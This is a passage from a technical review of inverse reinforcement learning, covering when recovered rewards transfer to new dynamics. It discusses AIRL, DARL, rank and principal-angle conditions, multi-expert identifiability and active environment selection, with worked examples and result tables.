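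Such restrictions help only if the true reward satisfies them and the algorithm always returns a reward that does. Skalse and Abate also describe a weaker, probabilistic version. If the true reward is probably simple and the algorithm looks for a simple reward, the result may be right with high probability, even though the worst case is still possible. This may be the best argument for expecting transfer to work outside the laboratory, but it depends on what counts as simple. For example, counting nonzero entries would not distinguish the advantage reward in the table from the true reward, because each has one.

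Skalse and Abate prove that every reward that fits a soft-optimal expert ranks all policies in the original environment in the same order as the true reward. A retraining test in that environment therefore cannot detect the ambiguity among these rewards.

### Experts who are less rational than the model assumes

All of this assumes that the expert follows the model exactly, but the recovered reward can still rank policies correctly if the expert is more random than the model assumes. Suppose the reward for action a is 1 higher than for b, and the expert's entropy bonus has a weight of 2 instead of the assumed 1. The expert chooses a 62% of the time, so the inferred gap is 0.5. The recovered reward is half the size of the true one, but it ranks all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that the soft-optimal model is robust to a wrong weight in general, and that this is the only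 error it is robust to if the recovered reward must rank all policies correctly. The weight has to be the same in every state, so the result doesn't cover an expert who is careful at some junctions and careless at others.

Other kinds of imperfect behaviour can make the recovered reward wrong even in the original environment. Like a soft-optimal agent, a *Boltzmann-rational* expert favours better actions but sometimes takes worse ones. However, it values each action as if it would act optimally afterwards, with no entropy bonus. Suppose x leads to a junction with three equally good exits and a total reward of 1, while y leads to a single exit and a total of 0.9. This expert chooses x 52% of the time. A soft-optimal agent would get an entropy bonus of log 3, or 1.10, at the junction and would choose x 77% of the time. Fitting a soft-optimal model to this expert's choices therefore gives the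 route through x a reward about 1 lower than the route through y. An agent that maximises the recovered reward then takes y, the worse route.

Short-sighted experts cause a similar error. Someone with a discount factor of 0.5 prefers a reward of 1 now to 1.5 at the next step, because the later reward is worth only 0.75 to them. If the reward is inferred from this choice assuming γ = 0.9, the later reward must be below about 1.11. An agent trained on the inferred reward with γ = 0.9 also takes the immediate reward, although the true later reward would be worth 1.35 at that discount factor. People may not have a fixed discount factor. Skalse and Abate cite extensive behavioural research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones.

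Mistaken beliefs about the dynamics are just as harmful. An expert who wrongly thinks a door is locked will avoid it. If we model the expert as knowing the door is unlocked, we will infer that they dislike whatever is behind it. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny mismatch in either the dynamics or the discount factor makes it impossible to guarantee that the inferred reward's distance from the true reward is below 0.5.

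These are again worst cases. In experiments that Skalse and Abate cite, wrong models of the expert led to large errors in the reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. A better model of the expert is therefore worth having, but it is hard to learn both the model and the reward from the same demonstrations. For example, an expert who maximises a reward behaves identically to one who minimises its negative, so we can't tell them apart from behaviour alone.

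### Errors that more demonstrations would fix

Very small differences in behaviour can also make an expert model fail. If the reward for a is 0.01 higher than for b, a soft-optimal expert chooses a 50.25% of the time, and if it is 0.01 lower, 49.75% of the time. The two rewards favour opposite actions, but telling them apart takes tens of thousands of recorded choices. More recordings will help if the difference comes from having too few, but if it comes from a slight, consistent habit of the expert, they will only strengthen the apparent evidence for the wrong reward.

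Missing coverage is another problem that more data can solve. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates it from shaping. For fixed dynamics and a fixed distribution of starting states, the expert's behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and changes to the reward in states that the expert has zero probability of entering. A soft-optimal expert has some chance of taking every action, so with unlimited data the second exception covers only states that no behaviour could reach from those starting states. Demonstrations that start elsewhere can fill these gaps. With a realistic number of demonstrations, the gaps also include every state that the expert rarely reaches, such as the far end of the corridor where the fresh agent found an error. More demonstrations from the same starting states will eventually cover those.

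A failed transfer test can have either cause, because new dynamics may take an agent to states that are missing from the data. One way to tell which cause applies is to check where the agent went wrong. If it was in a state that the demonstrations hardly cover, more coverage may solve the problem. But in the rearranged maze, the robot got stuck pushing east in cell 2, a move the expert had made in every recording, so more recordings from the old maze would only have confirmed that the move deserved a reward of 0.

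## State-only rewards and the transfer claims of adversarial methods

A reward that depends only on the state cannot favour an action for its own sake. In the swapped-actions example, it gives x and y the same reward in S, so the expert's preference for x can only come from a higher reward in G than in E. That explanation is correct and still holds after the swap. Fu and colleagues built the second version of AIRL on this idea.

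### Splitting the learned function

The training loop stays the same, but the function f inside the discriminator now has two parts:

f(s,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is a state-only reward, and the other two terms are potential shaping with h as the potential. During training, f has to assign different values to good and bad actions. Because g doesn't depend on the action, the term γh(s′) makes this distinction by scoring the state the action led to. After training, one keeps g and discards h.

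In a deterministic environment, the ideal f is the advantage. If the true reward r depends only on the state, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), so g = r and h = V is a solution. Fu and colleagues prove that this solution is unique, up to constants added to g and h, if the states are linked in a way explained below.

"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" calls a reward *disentangled* with respect to a set of dynamics if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under all of them. The advantage reward from the small maze is not disentangled with respect to any set that includes the rearranged maze, because there it keeps the robot pushing against the wall.

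### Why linked states matter

Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. Suppose all states are linked and the true reward is state-only. Then, by Fu and colleagues' main theorem, any state-only reward r′ that explains the expert in the training environment is disentangled with respect to all dynamics.

The proof starts from the fact that r′ can differ from r only by shaping with some potential Φ:

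r′(s) = r(s) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

Neither r′ nor r depends on the action, so E[Φ(s′)] must be the same for every action available in s. If the dynamics are deterministic, all successors of s must have the same potential. Linked states therefore have equal potentials, and if all states are linked, Φ is a constant c. The two rewards then differ only by the constant −(1 − γ)c.

This condition fails for a robot on a chessboard that must move one square up, down, left or right at every step. Each move takes it to a square of the other colour, so no black square is linked to a white one. Let the potential be 10 on white squares and 0 on black ones, with γ = 0.9. Shaping then adds 9 to the reward on every black square and subtracts 10 on every white square. The shaped reward still depends only on the state, and the changes cancel as long as the robot alternates between colours. But if the robot can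 stand still in a new environment, it can stay on a black square and collect an extra 9 at every step. Allowing it to stand still during training would have linked the two colours and ruled this reward out.

Even when the condition holds, the unknown constant can bias the agent in tasks whose runs vary in length, just as reward normalisation can.

A further theorem states the converse, that a reward disentangled with respect to all dynamics must be state-only. The proof uses an example much like the one with swapped actions. The theorem must assume that the true reward is state-only, since otherwise the true reward would itself be a counterexample. The theorem is also too strong for rewards that depend on the next state, because potential shaping computed from the state the agent actually reaches cancels under any dynamics. Only shaping that has the old dynamics built in does harm.

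### The original experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on randomly generated problems with 16 states and four actions. The agent always started in state 1, and the true reward was 1 for any action taken in state 0. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward up to a constant, while the state-action version recovered a shaped advantage. They then drew a new transition matrix and computed a policy for each learned reward. The policy for the state-only reward performed optimally, while the policy for the state-action reward did only slightly better than a random policy.

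The two larger tests used simulated robots. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a maze by going left around a wall during training and right around it afterwards. In the other, a four-legged ant learned to run forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. They trained policies on the recovered rewards in the changed environments and averaged the scores over five runs. The table also includes GAN-GCL, the earlier method that scores entire trajectories, and a GAIL policy reused without further training.

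| Reward or policy | Maze with moved wall | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL, state-action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAIL policy, reused | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| AIRL, state-action | Takes the old, blocked path | Does not move forward |
| AIRL, state-only | Reaches the goal consistently | 130.3 |
| True reward | | 315.5 |

The ant trained on the state-only AIRL reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, whereas the original ant ran sideways. The GAIL policy had been nearly optimal on the original ant, so copying its behaviour would not have helped. The new gait is strong evidence that the reward contained something about the goal. But the ant's score of 130.3 is only 41% of what the same algorithm reached on the true reward, which doesn't fit Fu and colleagues' description of the transferred behaviour as "optimal or near-optimal".

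In the robot tasks, g was a linear function of the state, while h was a neural network. A linear function can reward forward speed but has limited capacity to represent complicated shaping, so g's linear form, as well as its dependence on state alone, may have helped the reward transfer. Fu and colleagues also reduced forgetting by training the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds, which may have helped too. The policy buffer in IRL++ keeps a longer history.

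### True rewards that depend on actions

A state-only reward cannot represent penalties for fuel use, wear or effort, such as the effort penalty in Half-Cheetah. In Fu and colleagues' imitation tests on Half-Cheetah, policies trained with a state-action reward scored 1,840, about the same as the expert's 1,811, but those trained with a state-only reward scored 892. Restricting the reward to states lowered scores by only about 12% on the Ant robot and 2% on Swimmer.

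Luo and colleagues consider the state-only assumption too strict and try to remove the shaping from a state-action reward instead. Their method, DARL, passes the state and the action through two separate encoders, and the discriminator receives only the resulting codes. Training penalises the codes for containing information about the next state. With less of this information, the discriminator can't easily reward an action for the state it leads to. The final reward is the average over discriminators saved every five rounds during 500 rounds of training.

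To test transfer, the researchers varied gravity. They drew 20 values between −18.0 and −5.3, where normal gravity is −9.8, and picked one at random for each run. They then trained policies on the frozen rewards under these conditions. After each policy update, they checked whether the returns under the learned and true rewards had moved in the same direction. The table gives the percentage of updates for which this was true.

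| Robot | DARL | AIRL, state-only | AIRL, state-action | GAIL | GAIL with stored experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 91 | 57 | 53 | 26 | 65 |
| Half-Cheetah | 92 | 29 | 51 | 63 | 33 |
| Hopper | 93 | 56 | 24 | 70 | 75 |
| Walker | 94 | 61 | 42 | 60 | 74 |

Random guessing would give about 50%, so the state-only AIRL reward was little better than guessing on three robots and worse on Half-Cheetah. GAIL with stored experience beat the AIRL reward on all four, although GAIL does not separate the reward from the dynamics. Policies trained on DARL's reward came close to those trained on the true reward, and the other methods failed to train a good policy.

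The percentages are a rough measure, because they count a tiny change in return as much as a large one, and each reward is judged on the policies it produced. A separate experiment on Half-Cheetah gives better evidence that hiding the next state helps. Without the penalty, DARL's reward could train a policy under normal gravity, but under changed gravity the policy learned nothing. Too large a penalty, however, removes information that the reward needs. DARL has no theorem comparable to AIRL's.

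### Dynamics with random outcomes

The proof of the main theorem has a gap when an action can have several outcomes. Shaping then only has to give every action the same *average* potential, so the individual outcomes can have different potentials.

Suppose that in every state, action x leads to A or B with equal probability and action y always leads to C. The true rewards are 1 in A, 0 in B and 0.4 in C, so x is worth 0.5 on average and y is worth 0.4. Every state can lead to A, B and C, so these three states are linked. A reward of 0.5 in A, 0.5 in B and 0.4 in C gives the actions the same averages and explains the expert's behaviour just as well. If the dynamics change so that x always leads to B, y is better under the true reward, by 0.4 to 0, but x is still better under the other reward, by 0.5 to 0.4.

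AIRL's ideal discriminator also gives the wrong reward in this example. At the ideal, f equals log π(a|s), which is the same whether x led to A or to B. The potential h must therefore be equal in A and B, and because the expert behaves identically in every state, g must be equal in both states too. However, Fu and colleagues restrict their proof that AIRL recovers the true reward to deterministic environments. In random ones, they describe f as a single-sample estimate of the advantage.

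The reward can be unambiguous even when outcomes are random. In a problem with 16 states and four actions, requiring all four actions to give the same average potential produces three equations per state, or 48 equations for 16 potentials. If the transition probabilities are drawn at random, a constant potential is almost certainly the only solution. In the example with A, B and C, every state gives the same equation, which allows a harmful potential. The expert therefore needs enough different choices between outcomes, which linked states alone don't guarantee.

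Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, address the sampling problem by learning a model of the dynamics. They replace h(s′) with its average over the outcomes that the model predicts:

f(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE_model[h(s′)] − h(s)

The result no longer depends on which outcome occurred, so f can equal log π(a|s). But R may now depend on the action, which brings back the ambiguity that AIRL's state-only reward was meant to remove.

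The method works well for imitation. Zhan and colleagues added random noise to the simulated robots and trained on ten expert runs. Their learner scored 2,509 on Walker, 2,408 on Hopper and 889 on Half-Cheetah. AIRL scored 1,171, 2,092 and 464, and took ten times as many environment steps. These scores measure how well a policy copes with noise that was present throughout training and don't show whether R would work under different dynamics.

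Zhan and colleagues also prove a bound on the reward error that an imperfect model causes. If the model's error is at most ε and there are |S| states, the bound is

γ/(1 − γ) × |S| × ε × R_max

where R_max is the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.99, 1,000 states and ε = 0.001, this is 99 times the largest reward. The bound does go to zero as the model becomes exact, but it says almost nothing about models of realistic accuracy.

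### The matrix-rank condition

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition on the training environment in terms of the rank of P − I. The matrix P averages the dynamics over the expert's actions, so its entry in row s and column s′ is the probability that the expert moves from s to s′, and I is the identity matrix. With n states, the rank (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most n − 1, because each row of P − I adds up to zero. According to the paper, AIRL recovers a disentangled reward if the rank equals n − 1 and the discount factor is close to 1.

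They support the change with a three-state example that fails the new condition. From state 2, the expert moves to state 1, 2 or 3 with probability ⅓ each, and it can never leave state 1 or 3. P − I therefore has rank 1 instead of the required 2, and they conclude that AIRL cannot recover the reward.

But P can be the same whether the expert or chance determines the next state. If state 2 has three actions, one for each next state, and the expert picks them equally often, the original proof applies, so states 1, 2 and 3 must have equal potentials and the reward is recoverable up to a constant. If state 2 has only one action, which leads to each of those next states with equal probability, the expert has no choice to make and its behaviour is consistent with any reward.

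The condition can also hold when the reward is ambiguous, so the rank of P − I doesn't settle whether a reward will transfer. In the example with A, B and C, P − I has rank 2, as required, yet a wrong reward fits the expert perfectly. The error in the argument is to set the difference between the recovered and true rewards to zero before solving for the potential, which assumes what the argument was meant to prove.

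Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how often the rank condition holds when the dynamics are unknown. They model each row of P as drawn uniformly from all probability distributions over the next state. The rank of P − I is the number of its nonzero *singular values*, which measure how much the matrix stretches different directions. Using random matrix theory, they show that for large n exactly one singular value is zero, and the others differ from 1 by an amount that shrinks at least about as fast as n^(−1/4). The condition therefore holds with high probability, and simulations with 900 and 2,500 states support this result.

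Such matrices are very different from a robot's environment. Random rows allow a move from any state to any other, whereas a robot in a maze with 2,500 cells can reach at most five cells in one step, counting the one it is in. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou extend the result to environments with a few known obstacles, but in their simulations the singular values move further from 1 as the barriers widen. They acknowledge that the theory allows only limited prior information of this kind. Even where the rank condition holds, the example with A, B and C shows that it isn't enough.

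### Repeating the maze and ant tests

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou conclude that poor transfer is due to the choice of training algorithm rather than to AIRL itself. Other researchers had already reported poor transfer on AIRL's own tasks. In *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arnob (2020) replaced the original policy training with soft actor-critic, which learns from stored experience and needs fewer environment steps. Arnob recovered a state-only reward and averaged the results over ten seeds.

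In the maze, the policy reached the goal after the wall had moved, but performance varied widely between runs. It improved and became more consistent when an already trained policy acted for up to 100 steps before the learner took over. Transfer failed on the disabled ant. Arnob suggests that the way the original test changed the ant's legs may have made relearning easier, and calls for experiments with other bodies.

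In these tests, Arnob continued training the policy from the original environment instead of starting with a fresh agent. That policy explored little, which may have contributed to the failure on the ant. Soft actor-critic averaged 1,089 on the disabled ant when trained on the true reward, more than three times the 315.5 in the original study. AIRL's 130.3 is therefore even further below what the disabled ant can achieve, although a stronger algorithm might also have scored higher with AIRL's reward.

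Zhang and colleagues repeated both tests successfully. They learned the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which, like the original study's algorithm, trains only on data from the current policy. They then used soft actor-critic to train a policy on the recovered reward in the new environment. They also tried two transfers to a more complicated maze and one to an ant with legs twice as long. In all five tests, the results over five seeds were close to those from training on the true reward. Transfer was poor when they used soft actor-critic instead of PPO to learn the reward.

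Rewards saved at five random points late in training worked about as well as the final one, so the successes didn't depend on a lucky stopping point. The ant's reward, however, took longer to learn and was still changing after 4 million steps.

Neither of the two explanations for why the algorithm matters is convincing. The comparison between the algorithms is better evidence that it does. Zhang and colleagues prove that the entropy bonus in soft actor-critic adds a term to the recovered reward that depends on the expert's policy, and therefore on the old dynamics. But AIRL's policy reward, f − log π, already contains an entropy bonus whichever algorithm optimises it, and the original study added another, with a weight of 1.0 in the maze and 0.1 on the ant. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou instead blame noise from reweighting old data to match the current policy, but standard soft actor-critic doesn't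 reweight its data this way.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou report the same five transfers, also with five seeds, but two of them also worked on the other paper, so their results aren't an independent replication. The AIRL score that Zeng and colleagues list for the disabled ant is so close to the original figure that it may not come from a new run.

Zhang and colleagues replicated the maze result, and Arnob succeeded less reliably. On a similar maze, however, Gleave and colleagues' state-only AIRL rewards had failed even the retraining test, which leaves the wall in place. For the disabled ant, Zhang and colleagues succeeded and Arnob failed. These two results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different algorithms to learn the reward and different starting policies for the transfer. A direct test would use one algorithm to train new agents on the rewards from both methods.

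## Learning from several environments so that the reward transfers

Restricting the reward to states does not help when the expert's reward depends on actions. Demonstrations of the same task under different dynamics can identify the reward without that restriction, because a candidate reward must then be consistent with the expert's behaviour in every environment.

In the swapped-actions example, what an agent does in S depends on two numbers. The first, a, is the reward for taking x minus the reward for taking y. The second, d, is as before the reward for the final step in G minus that in E. In the original environment, x leads to G, and the expert's choices show that a + d = 1. The true reward (a = 0, d = 1), the advantage reward (a = 1, d = 0) and the exaggerated reward (a = −200, d = 201) all satisfy this equation.

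Suppose the same expert also acts in the swapped environment, where x leads to E. Now y is better by 1, so the expert picks it 73% of the time, which gives a − d = −1. Each equation on its own has infinitely many solutions, but only a = 0 and d = 1 satisfy both.

### The two-environment theorem and the rank condition

Cao and colleagues prove the general version. In each environment, the expert's policy determines the reward except for the unknown value function v. If the two experts have the same reward, the two expressions for it must be equal:

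log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)]

Each state and action gives one such equation, and the unknowns are the two values v₁(s) and v₂(s) for every state. With 100 states and four actions, that makes 400 equations for 200 unknowns. Adding a constant to the reward never changes a soft-optimal policy in a task that doesn't end, so the equations always leave one constant free. If they leave nothing else free, the two experts' policies determine the reward up to that constant. The equations may have no solution, in which case no single reward explains both experts' policies.

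Cao and colleagues' condition is hard to check in practice. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation of a matrix's rank. For each action a, they place the matrices I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ side by side, where T¹ₐ and T²ₐ are the tables of transition probabilities for that action in the two environments and I is the identity matrix. They then stack the results for all actions. With |S| states, the stacked matrix has 2|S| columns, and the two policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if its rank is 2|S| − 1.

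Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems, each with 18 states and five actions, and the condition held in all of them. It also held in a 100-cell grid where the robot moved at random 40% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other. The condition can therefore hold even when the two environments are quite similar, at least when the policies are known exactly.

If two experts differ only in their discount factors and the true reward is state-only, the condition for recovering it is the same as with a single expert. The condition fails in the earlier example where x leads to A or B at random. The two candidate rewards give x the same average whatever the discount factor, so both are consistent with the behaviour of patient and impatient experts. Changing the dynamics so that x always leads to A would distinguish the two rewards.

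### When no number of experts is enough

Some rewards stay ambiguous no matter how many environments the expert acts in. Suppose the state includes the weather, which the agent cannot affect. Adding 5 to the reward on every rainy day then changes no choice in any environment, so we cannot tell from any expert's behaviour whether the 5 was added. Rolland and colleagues prove this for every variable whose next value depends only on its current one. Such variables are common in economics, where a firm cannot control the market it sells in.

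This ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent can't influence the weather in the new environment either. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a second test, which checks only whether every reward that fits the observed experts leads to an optimal policy in one particular new environment. It uses a larger matrix that includes the equations for a hypothetical expert in the new environment, which add |S| unknown values. If the rank also rises by exactly |S|, the extra equations only determine those values and add no information about the reward, so any reward that fits the observed experts leads to an optimal policy there. If the rank rises by more, some reward that fits them leads to a suboptimal policy.

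Rolland and colleagues tried this on a grid with 400 states, where a wind of randomly changing direction pushes the agent. Four experts, each facing a different distribution of winds, were enough to train an optimal policy for other wind distributions, although the reward itself remained ambiguous. A fifth expert added nothing. They suspect that the number of experts needed depends on how many directions the wind can take.

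The result was similar for an investment model, also with 400 states, in which a firm chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. With experts under two levels of volatility, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799, but the test for a third, much higher level still passed. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, remaining capital and investment), the same two experts determined it exactly.

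### Why the angle between environments matters

Both tests assume perfect knowledge of the experts' policies. With a finite number of recordings, a pair of environments can pass the rank test and still be almost useless.

If the second environment is the leaky one, where y leads to G 1% of the time, the expert's behaviour there shows that a + 0.99d = 0.99. Together with a + d = 1, this again has only one solution, a = 0 and d = 1. But subtracting one equation from the other leaves 0.01d = 0.01, so a small error in either gap changes d a lot. If sampling error makes the second gap look like 1.00 instead of 0.99, the solution becomes d = 0, which is the advantage reward and fails after the swap.

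After the swap, the agent chooses wrongly if its estimate of d is below 0.5. Estimating d with a standard error of 0.25, half the distance between that threshold and the true value, takes about 40 recorded choices in each of the original and swapped environments, but about 1.6 million in each of the original and leaky ones.

Each equation is a line in a plane with axes a and d. Sampling error shifts a line slightly sideways. The lines for the original and swapped environments cross at a right angle, so their crossing point moves only slightly. The lines for the original and leaky environments cross at about 0.3 degrees, so a tiny shift moves their crossing point a long way.

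*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) extends this to any number of states. In each environment, the reward changes equivalent to potential shaping form a subspace with one dimension per state. The paper compares two such subspaces using their *principal angles*. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. The first angle is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward counts as shaping under any dynamics. The second is zero exactly when the rank condition fails. If it is very small but nonzero, the condition only just holds.

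Their own example has two states and gives a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, the action has no effect on the next state, so the expert chooses at random. In the second, one action in state 0 slightly raises the chance of staying there. If the increase is one percentage point, the expert takes that action about 49.8% of the time. Under the negated reward, which is higher in state 0, the expert would take it about 50.2% of the time, so the negated reward fits both experts almost perfectly even though the rank condition holds. In a new environment where the agent can choose whether to stay in state 1, a soft-optimal agent with the true reward leaves about 34% of the time, and one with the negated reward leaves about 64% of the time.

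### Guarantees for two experts and for one

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's main theorem covers a recovered reward under which each of two experts is within ε̂ of optimal. An agent trained on that reward then loses at most

ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2))

under any dynamics, where θ₂ is the second principal angle between the experts' environments, and η and σ are constants that depend on the entropy bonus and the problem. For small angles, halving the angle makes the bound four times as large.

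The theorem assumes that the expert visits every state with at least some minimum probability. Its constants are also very large for the usual entropy bonus. With four actions, γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and a bonus of weight 1, two of the factors in the bound multiply to about 8 × 10¹⁵. The theorem is therefore useful for comparing pairs of environments, but not for predicting how well a reward will perform. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that the bound describes the worst case, and that a different kind of entropy bonus keeps the constants from growing exponentially.

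A second theorem covers a reward learned from one expert. The possible loss in a new environment grows with D² sin²(θ_max), where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics and D is the largest distance between any two rewards that the method may return. If the dynamics barely change, θ_max is small and so is the extra loss. Skalse and Abate's result that no change in the dynamics is small enough to be safe doesn't apply here, because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of the rewards and don't let them depend on the next state. The size limit rules out the exaggerated reward that failed after a 1% leak.

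They tested the two-expert result on a windy grid, with a north wind for one expert and an east wind for the other. The probability that the wind pushed the agent ranged from 1% to 100%, and the number of demonstrations per expert ranged from a thousand to a million. Stronger winds made the two environments more different and increased the second angle. As the theorem predicts, the recovered rewards then transferred better to a grid with a south wind and to a windless grid with the actions swapped around.

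Learning from several experts increases the computation needed for each reward update. The algorithm that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyse is a nested loop that solves one forward problem per environment before every update. It returns the average of the rewards from all rounds instead of the last reward, so the guarantee applies to the reward that a new agent would use.

### Designing environments for the expert

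If the learner can choose where the expert demonstrates the task, it can look for environments that expose its uncertainty about the reward. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) proposed a method that keeps a probability distribution over rewards, as PolicyWalk does, and updates it after each demonstration. For each available environment, the method then finds the policy with the lowest average loss under that distribution. The expert gives the next demonstration in the environment where this minimum loss is largest.

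Suppose the true reward and the advantage reward from the swapped-actions example are equally plausible. In the original environment, x is the better action under both, so a policy that picks x has no expected loss. In the swapped environment, y is better by 1 under the true reward, but x is better by 1 under the advantage reward. Every policy has an expected loss of 0.5 there, so the method selects the swapped environment for a demonstration. If the expected loss falls to zero in every available environment, optimising the average of the plausible rewards gives an optimal policy in all of them.

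In one maze task with three goals, the expert always walks to the nearest one and avoids squares of lava. Repeating the demonstration in the same maze never reveals the other two goals. Kleine Buening and colleagues developed a method that changes the walls between demonstrations, and it located all the goals and most of the lava using three mazes. They also built a version based on AIRL for problems with continuous states. Their experiments showed better transfer from fewer demonstrations, but they did not prove how many demonstrations the method needs.

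### Choosing dynamics by information gain

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives such a proof for a different selection rule. In each round, the learner picks one entry from a fixed list of possible dynamics and receives m demonstrations.

The rule depends on how much a demonstration can reveal about the reward. Demonstrations under given dynamics carry information about a small change in the reward only when that change would noticeably alter the expert's behaviour under those dynamics. The curvature of the soft-optimal value with respect to the reward's parameters measures how sensitive the behaviour is to changes in every direction.

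In the swapped-actions example, raising a and lowering d by the same amount doesn't affect the expert's behaviour in the original environment, so that environment has zero curvature in this direction. The leaky environment has a little curvature, and the swapped environment has 40,000 times as much as the leaky one, so it needs only 1/40,000 as many recordings. After some demonstrations in the original environment, the swapped one therefore offers by far the largest *information gain*, meaning that it reveals the most about what those demonstrations left uncertain.

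The curvature depends on the true reward, which the learner doesn't know. The method therefore has two phases:

1. In the warm-up, the learner cycles through all available dynamics in turn and estimates the reward from the demonstrations.
2. In the active phase, it uses the current estimate to calculate the information gain of each available option. It asks for demonstrations under the dynamics with the largest gain, updates the reward and repeats.

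After n rounds, and ignoring logarithms, the loss from using the recovered reward is at most proportional to

d⋆ × d_U / (nm)

under every dynamics on the list. Here d_U is the number of independent directions of the reward that the list as a whole can reveal, and d⋆ is a similar number that also reflects the noise in the demonstrations. Doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the bound. The reward error itself shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, but a small error in the reward causes a loss proportional to its square.

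In the two-phase method, the number of available dynamics affects only how long the warm-up has to last. If the learner instead cycles through the list for the whole budget and only one of 100 environments is informative, 99% of the demonstrations provide almost no information. The two-phase method's guarantee holds only if the warm-up takes up at most half the budget and the learner doesn't collect too many demonstrations per round.

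For dynamics that are not on the list, the bound has an additional term that does not shrink with more data and can only be reduced by choosing a better list of environments. This term covers directions of the reward that matter in the new environment but cannot be learned from any environment on the list. For example, if the agent cannot control the weather in any available environment, no amount of data will reveal the reward for rain, and the agent may choose badly in a new environment where it can take shelter in a drier region.

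These results assume finitely many states and actions, a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and an expert who is soft-optimal with a known weight on the entropy bonus. If the assumed weight is wrong, the guarantees still hold, with an extra error proportional to how far the expert is from optimal under the assumed model.

### What active choice gains in practice

The experiments used small random problems with 20 states, five actions and ten available dynamics. After 100 demonstrations, the researchers trained policies on each recovered reward under 1,000 new dynamics. The table gives the largest loss, multiplied by 100. The dynamics in the uniform lists all differed from one another to a similar degree, while the mixed lists contained some that were nearly redundant and others that were unlike the rest. RIME is an imitation method that learns one policy from experts under several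 dynamics.

| Method | Uniform list | Mixed list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice with warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Cycling through the list | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' environment design | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| RIME | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
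| GAIL, one environment | 26.6 | 96.1 |

With one environment, the recovered reward did worse under new dynamics than a cloned policy, contrary to the usual argument for learning rewards. With ten environments in a uniform list, cycling through them removed most of the loss, and active choice added little. Active choice made a large difference in the mixed lists, where it mostly selected dynamics whose rewards transferred well to many others and the one least like the rest.

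A second experiment used 100 random mazes with 49 cells and three goals. Active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that cycling reached with 100, the largest saving the paper reports. However, the guarantee does not cover this version. With a warm-up of a third of the budget, the method caught up only after about 60 demonstrations. The warm-up that the proof requires is therefore probably much longer than necessary, but nobody has yet proved that skipping it is safe.

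The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In these mazes, a soft-optimal expert moves at random, which reveals that all the cells it can reach have the same reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule tends to avoid such mazes, since no policy can do much worse than the best one there. Their rule also requires more computation. At round k, it solves a number of forward problems proportional to k times the number of available environments, whereas the information-gain rule reuses policies already computed during the reward updates.

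The advantage of unsolvable mazes depends heavily on how the learner models the expert. A person who finds every goal blocked might stop or search for a gap in the wall, and a learner that models the expert as moving randomly would infer the wrong reward from either behaviour. The experiments used simulated experts that matched the model exactly, and tables instead of neural networks.

### Estimating the reward and planning together

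The methods so far freeze a reward and then train an agent on it. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) ask whether it would be better to learn the reward and train the agent at the same time. They use expert demonstrations from one source environment and recorded transitions, which need not come from an expert, from one target environment. An anchor action selects one of the many rewards that fit the expert, as in the economists' models, so the method doesn't remove the ambiguity.

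The sequential method estimates a value function in the source environment, calculates the reward from it, and uses that reward to plan in the target environment. If the value function does not quite satisfy the Bellman equation, the error becomes part of the reward, and planning then optimises for the error along with the task.

The joint method can correct for this because the size of the error can be calculated from the mismatch in the source equation. Suppose a value q should satisfy q = 1 + 0.9q, so the correct answer is 10, but the fitting procedure stops at 9.8. The right-hand side is then 9.82, which is 0.02 more than the left. Dividing this mismatch by 1 − 0.9 gives 0.2, the amount missing from q. The sequential method passes on 9.8 as if it were correct. In the joint system, the target equation includes the source mismatch, weighted to cancel the error's effect.

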